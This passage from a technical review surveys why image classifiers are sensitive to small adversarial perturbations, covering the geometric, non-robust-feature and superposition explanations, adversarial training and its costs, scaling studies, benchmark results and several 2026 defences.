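| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that higher resolution makes adversarial perturbations easier to find. The change needed per value did shrink, but the L2 length of the perturbation increased. If the extra pixels only repeated existing ones, the change per value would stay the same and the length would grow 6.25 times. If the images were spread evenly over the input space, the theorem would give the same length at every resolution. The measurements fall between these two cases.

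The experiment can't isolate the effect of geometry, because larger pictures also contain finer detail and so may have more non-robust features. The change per value fell most for the image generators, and a network may have to tell their pictures apart by faint traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks themselves are responsible.

### Networks with random weights

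Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a result that doesn't depend on how images are distributed. "Most" refers to a random choice of weights. For any fixed image $x$ with values of at most 1 in size, a two-class network with random weights has a probability of at least 95% of changing its prediction after one gradient step of bounded length. If most of the image's $d$ values are not close to zero, that length is of the order of

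$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, no shorter distance is possible in general, because a linear classifier with random weights needs as much.

The proof has three parts. With high probability, the output has a size of at most $a$, the gradient at the image has a length of at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

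$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than enough to reverse its sign. A slightly longer argument shows that a single straight step also works.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for ReLU. The main restriction is that it applies only to untrained networks, and training could move the boundaries closer to the images or farther away. The theorem does show that a network can be highly sensitive before it has learned any features from data.

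### Many features in the same neurons

A network layer with 512 neurons can represent more than 512 features if each feature is a direction across many neurons and the directions are allowed to overlap. This is called superposition. Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. When the network reads feature $j$ from the neurons' combined activity $h$, it gets

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i.$$

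The sum is interference from the other features, and it stays small for ordinary images because few features are active at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the reading, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. A perturbation could therefore activate *dog* by slightly strengthening many features that have nothing to do with dogs.

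Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data led the networks to represent more of them and generally made the networks more sensitive. Adversarial training had the opposite effect. In the example they examined, the network with standard training had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

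Nobody can yet directly control superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so Gorton and Lewis could test only how adversarial training affects it. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition, and they see no other likely reason for the improvement. However, a network that ignores non-robust features may have less detail to reconstruct, which would also be consistent with the account by Ilyas and colleagues.

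Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a linear network whose best perturbation they could calculate. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, it is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. The match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, which the search would follow with or without overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that the formula alone doesn't establish the cause.

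The transfer results of Stevinson and colleagues are more informative. The success rate of transferred perturbations rose from 5% to 98% as the feature arrangements of separately trained networks became more similar. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and other photographs, compressing each image into a short list of numbers before the last layer. According to the survey, perturbations matched the overlap between classes more closely as this list became shorter. However, these networks were built to have overlap, and the measurements cover only the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of sensitivity.

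There is also evidence against a simple link between robustness and the number of features a network represents. Bereska et al. (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase both. The number of features rose on simple tasks when the network had ample capacity, but fell on complex tasks or when capacity was low.

### Observations that separate the accounts

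The relabelling experiment is the best evidence for predictive features. Geometry alone doesn't explain why perturbations towards *dog* teach a new network to recognise real dogs. Superposition explains it only if the perturbations also contain real features of dogs, or if the two networks' features overlap in similar ways. The random-weight theorem favours geometry over predictive features, because an untrained network can't be relying on patterns in the data.

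Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from the test images without changing the number of dimensions in the images, so dimension alone doesn't determine the distance. A geometric limit would be a distance that no training method could exceed. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but this doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right, because a network would lose accuracy if it gave up predictive features and also if it had less room to represent features without overlap.

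Several causes can operate in the same network. The features that share neurons may include faint predictive patterns, and a perturbation of a large image can spread over thousands of values, as in the linear account. Networks have been found to be vulnerable along the directions they use for classification, which fits the feature account. The perceptual-manifold account is a variant of the geometric one. A direct test of superposition would be to reduce the overlap between features in a full-sized network, keeping its training data and features the same, and then measure the distance to the decision boundary again.

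## How training, architecture and scale change the sensitivity

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to make a network less sensitive to small perturbations. It moves the decision boundaries away from the images, but takes more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Larger networks, more data and different network designs also reduce some kinds of sensitivity. Researchers have often measured those effects with image changes prepared in advance, which is a weaker test than searching for changes that fool each network.

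### Training against the worst perturbation

Standard training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within a limit:

$$\min_θ\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|δ\|_\infty \le ε} L\big(f_θ(x + δ),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. Neither has an exact solution in practice, so the algorithm alternates between them:

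1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent on each image. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and search again from the start.

The search for the worst perturbation has to be repeated after each training update because the update moves the decision boundaries. A perturbation that caused an error before the update may be harmless after it, and one in a different direction may now be the worst.

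Many training recipes use a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unchanged image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for the unchanged and perturbed images. A larger weight on the penalty favours robustness over accuracy on unchanged images.

### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with ten search steps takes about nine times as much computation as a standard training step. Training for longer doesn't always improve robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows an example of robust overfitting, in which the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then falls significantly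 with further training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy by comparing 186 adversarially trained networks with networks that had standard training. The adversarially trained networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column below covers only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture with standard training.

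| Images and limit | Networks | Mean accuracy, unchanged images | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

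Bunzel also reports larger gaps, of 7.7 to 29.5 points, between the robust networks and the best standard network on each dataset. These gaps are partly due to better architectures and extra training data, so the matched comparison gives a better estimate of the loss from adversarial training itself.

Adversarial training lowers a given architecture's accuracy on unchanged images, but a larger network trained on more data can be both more robust and more accurate. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 classify 93.7% of unchanged images correctly on average, six percentage points more than the average for all 98.

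### The highest robust accuracies

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's survey of July 2026 is 75.28%, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. A WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network, reached it with MeanSparse, a modification made after training, and classifies 93.6% of unchanged images correctly. The top network in an older copy of the leaderboard, in *RobustBench* by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, dates from March 2021 and reaches 66.56%. The record rose by almost nine points in about three years, but Bunzel's survey includes no networks from after 2024.

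ImageNet tests usually use half that limit, 4/255. Reznik and colleagues give AutoAttack results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 images:

| Network | Type | Weights | Unchanged images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
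| Swin-L | transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

With 1,000 images, each result has a margin of error of about three points. Bunzel gives a range of 26% to 64% for the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet networks, so Swin-L is close to the top. The two large networks differ by only two points, although one is convolutional and the other a transformer. Size seems to matter more than architecture here, but the ResNet-101 also had a shorter and simpler training schedule than the others, so the table can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

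### Protection against other kinds of change

Robustness within one norm guarantees little robustness in another. Suppose a network keeps its prediction for a CIFAR-10 image under every change of up to 8/255 per value. This covers all perturbations with an L2 length of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because none of them can change a single value by more than that. But a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 could change a single value by 127/255, far beyond the limit. Conversely, robustness up to an L2 length of 0.5 covers changing every value by the same amount only up to 2.3/255.

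Networks often do better than these guarantees, so researchers have to measure how far the protection extends. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the leaderboard's L-infinity list under three norms, including L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. It concludes that testing in several norms finds worst-case failures that testing in only one misses.

Training that protects a network against one type of change can fail completely against another. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. A network with standard training classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained for L-infinity robustness classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. The network that scored 31.1% had the highest robust accuracy of the three. They report that adversarial training helps on average over all the corruption types. The frequency trade-off described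 earlier explains why fog is an exception.

L-infinity training also gave little or no protection against shifts and rotations in the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues. Robust accuracy under one norm and limit therefore doesn't measure robustness in general, so the norm and limit need to be stated with it.

### How far scale can take adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem at 8/255. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the test loss. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

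$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^α} + \frac{B}{D^β} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become.

The fit suggested that earlier record-holding networks were too large and trained on too few images. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and used the same amount of computation. A larger run with 500 million images reached 73.71%, a record at the time.

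The same fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The record network needed a little over $10^{21}$. Because the prediction extends the curve to about a billion times more computation than the largest run, a small error in the fitted exponents would move the plateau. Its exact height is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that scale alone is an impractical way to reach 90%.

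Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar figure for people. Some of the perturbations that made their best network misclassify images also changed what people saw, and 727 images no longer clearly showed their original class. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, or 96.46% with the 727 images excluded.

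The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 perturbed images that the network misclassified. Their accuracy was 25% higher on the unperturbed versions, but they still misclassified more than a tenth of them, so some of these images were hard even without the perturbation. The search also looked for perturbations that mislead the network, and perturbations made to mislead people might lower their accuracy further.

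Since then, the record has risen by only 1.6 points, to 75.28%. This fits slow progress towards a plateau but can't show where the plateau is. The result applies only to one dataset of tiny images, and Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how much images whose true class has changed affect other benchmarks.

### Robust networks and human categories

Robust networks can still disagree with people about large, visible differences. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently assigned to different classes, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, but the narrow range shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

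Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared robustness under AutoAttack with similarity to human vision in 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation.

### Thirty-six models and six types of change

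Most widely used image models have had no adversarial training, but they differ enormously in size and training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 of them, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six types of change to ImageNet photographs:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
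- semi-transparent circles laid over the picture, at four strengths
- patterns of coloured polygons laid over the picture, in seven versions
- the main object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- the common corruptions of ImageNet-C
- drawings, embroidery and other artistic versions of the same classes

Each model's overall attack success rate is the mean of its average rates for the six types. Across models, this overall rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in weights. DINOv2-G, the largest version of the DINOv2 transformer, had the lowest overall rate, at 10.3%.

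These two slopes overlap, because larger models usually have more training data. The correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N,$$

with $D$ training images and $N$ weights. For a fixed model size, ten times more data is then worth only about half a point.

The DINOv2 family supports the effect of model size, because its four versions were all trained on the same 142 million images. The table gives the average success rates for four of the six types of change:

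| Type of change | ResNet-50, 26 million weights | DINOv2-S, 23 million | DINOv2-B, 87 million | DINOv2-L, 306 million | DINOv2-G, 1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 7.4% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Circles | 80.4% | 60.2% | 41.9% | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| Polygons | 81.9% | 39.7% | 21.9% | 10.9% | 8.1% |
| New background | 19.7% | 21.6% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

Similar comparisons suggest that half a point underestimates the effect of data. Two versions of CLIP with the same architecture, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images selected by related methods, averaged 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, which is close to the first estimate. A third version, trained on 2 billion images from other collections, averaged 18.5%, so the choice of images and other details of training can matter more than the number of images.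 Models trained on images collected automatically from the web had success rates about 7 points higher than other models trained on equally large datasets.

The training objective seemed to make less difference. Models trained to match images with text averaged 27.9%, those trained without labels 28.4%, and those trained on labelled images 34.3%, with wide overlap between the groups.

Models that handle overlays well rank high, because the two kinds of overlay make up a third of each model's score and results on them vary far more between models than results on colour changes. More importantly, every model faced the same ready-made changes, which were not optimised against any particular model. DINOv2-G's 10.3% therefore doesn't indicate how it would do under projected gradient descent, and Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as the next test.

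*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* used projected gradient descent to attack two models that answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy than LLaVA-1.5-13B but lost less of it under attack. A model that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose, so the smaller drop is only weak evidence that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust.

### People and masks

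Zimmerli and colleagues also showed six people 25 photographs at each of four mask strengths, using one of the most damaging polygon patterns. People and models chose between the same ten classes:

| | No mask | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
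| ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

People scored above 93% at every mask strength, so the masks left the objects recognisable. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people were more robust than every model, but this is true only for the heavy mask. Three models did better than people under the light mask, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 also did better under the medium one. People gave 150 answers at each strength, so a difference of two percentage points is three answers.

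The fine-tuned network comes from a separate experiment, in which Zimmerli and colleagues trained three copies of a pretrained ResNet-50 for three more passes over ImageNet, with light polygon masks on half of the images. This lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

The protection carried over to new shapes, heavier masks and a pattern turned by 45 degrees. Masks made of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons had success rates of 38.7% and 46.8% on the original network, but below 16% on all three fine-tuned copies. The protection did not carry over well to new colours. The copy trained on one colour scheme made more errors on two others, and all three copies did worse on a scheme none had seen. Training on varied shapes and two colour schemes helped most when both the shape and the colours were new.

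### Noise and filtering before the network

Some designs from 2026 add a component to an adversarially trained network. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add Gaussian noise to the image and then smooth it with a bilateral filter, both in training and in use. The filter replaces each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of its neighbours $q$:

$$I'(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q I(q)\; G_s\big(\|p - q\|\big)\; G_r\big(|I(p) - I(q)|\big).$$

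$G_s$ gives nearby pixels more weight, $G_r$ gives more weight to pixels of similar colour, and $W_p$ makes the weights add up to one. Pixels on the far side of an edge get little weight, so the filter removes faint texture but keeps outlines sharp.

Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering work against errors in differently shaped regions. Noise easily moves an image out of a thin region of errors, but not out of a thick one. A filter shrinks the perturbation, which helps if the errors lie near the limit on the perturbation's size, but not if they lie close to the original image.

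The first test of the filter and noise used a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. Under attacks of about 8/255, its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 1.0% with the filter, 25.5% with noise and 36.5% with both. Much of that gain came from the randomness, which makes the gradient less useful to the attack. When the attack averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise, accuracy with both fell to 18.9%.

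On adversarially trained networks the gains were smaller:

| Network | Unchanged images | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 88.96% | 61.60% | not needed |
| WideResNet-28-10, noise and filter | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-82-12 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.04% | 71.41% | not needed |
| WideResNet-82-12, noise and filter | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

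The last column gives the fairer test for a network with random noise. There, the largest network scores just below the 73.71% reached in 2024, with about 35% of the training computation. Its accuracy on unchanged images is almost three percentage points lower than with the same architecture without the extra steps. Stalder and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences in training and to using a third of the generated data.

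The researchers tested their design more carefully than many defences are tested, including with an attack written specifically for it. The design still improved accuracy under that attack, but without the especially large gains at higher limits. They suspect those gains come from the filter hiding the gradient. They trained each large network only once. On a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, noise alone worked about as well as noise and filtering together. RobustBench doesn't accept defences with random steps, because such steps often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

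### Changes inside the network

Two other additions have given smaller gains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. This raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points, but modestly reduced its accuracy on unchanged images. *S2O* (2026) uses statistics of the weights during adversarial training. It raised two transformers' accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.2 and 3.4 points on Imagenette, a small set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

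Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, changes how a network turns its final feature vector, $z$, into a class. An ordinary output layer has a weight vector $w_i$ for each class and computes the logit $z^\top w_i$. A distance-based layer stores a typical point for each class and picks the class whose point is nearest to $z$. Wang shows that a small change to $z$ usually alters the logit by a larger percentage than the distance. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, $z$ is nearly perpendicular to the weight vectors of most classes, so those logits are close to zero and even a small change is large by comparison. The distance's lower sensitivity also makes it harder for a distance-based layer to tell similar classes apart.

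However, the predicted class depends on differences between classes, not on percentage changes. With one fixed point per class, the squared distance is

$$\|z - w_i\|_2^2 = \|z\|_2^2 - 2\,z^\top w_i + \|w_i\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the class with the nearest point is also the one with the largest value of $z^\top w_i - \|w_i\|_2^2/2$. An ordinary output layer with suitable constants can compute this value and would then have the same decision boundaries. In Wang's experiment, a ResNet-34 with a distance-based layer and standard training kept high accuracy under perturbations that made an ordinary version's accuracy collapse. Because an ordinary layer can produce the same boundaries, any real gain must come from how the distance-based layer changes the rest of the network during training. Some of the apparent gain may come from gradients that are less useful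 for finding damaging perturbations.

Wang's final design combines stored class points with points computed from the current batch of images, using the predictions of an ordinary output layer. A small change to the input can abruptly alter the computed points, which makes standard gradient attacks unreliable. Wang therefore used AutoAttack on several substitute versions of the network and kept the most damaging perturbations. Under this test, the design improved existing robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. An attack tailored to the design by other researchers would be a stronger test, since Athalye and colleagues broke several earlier defences that had withstood their authors' own attacks.
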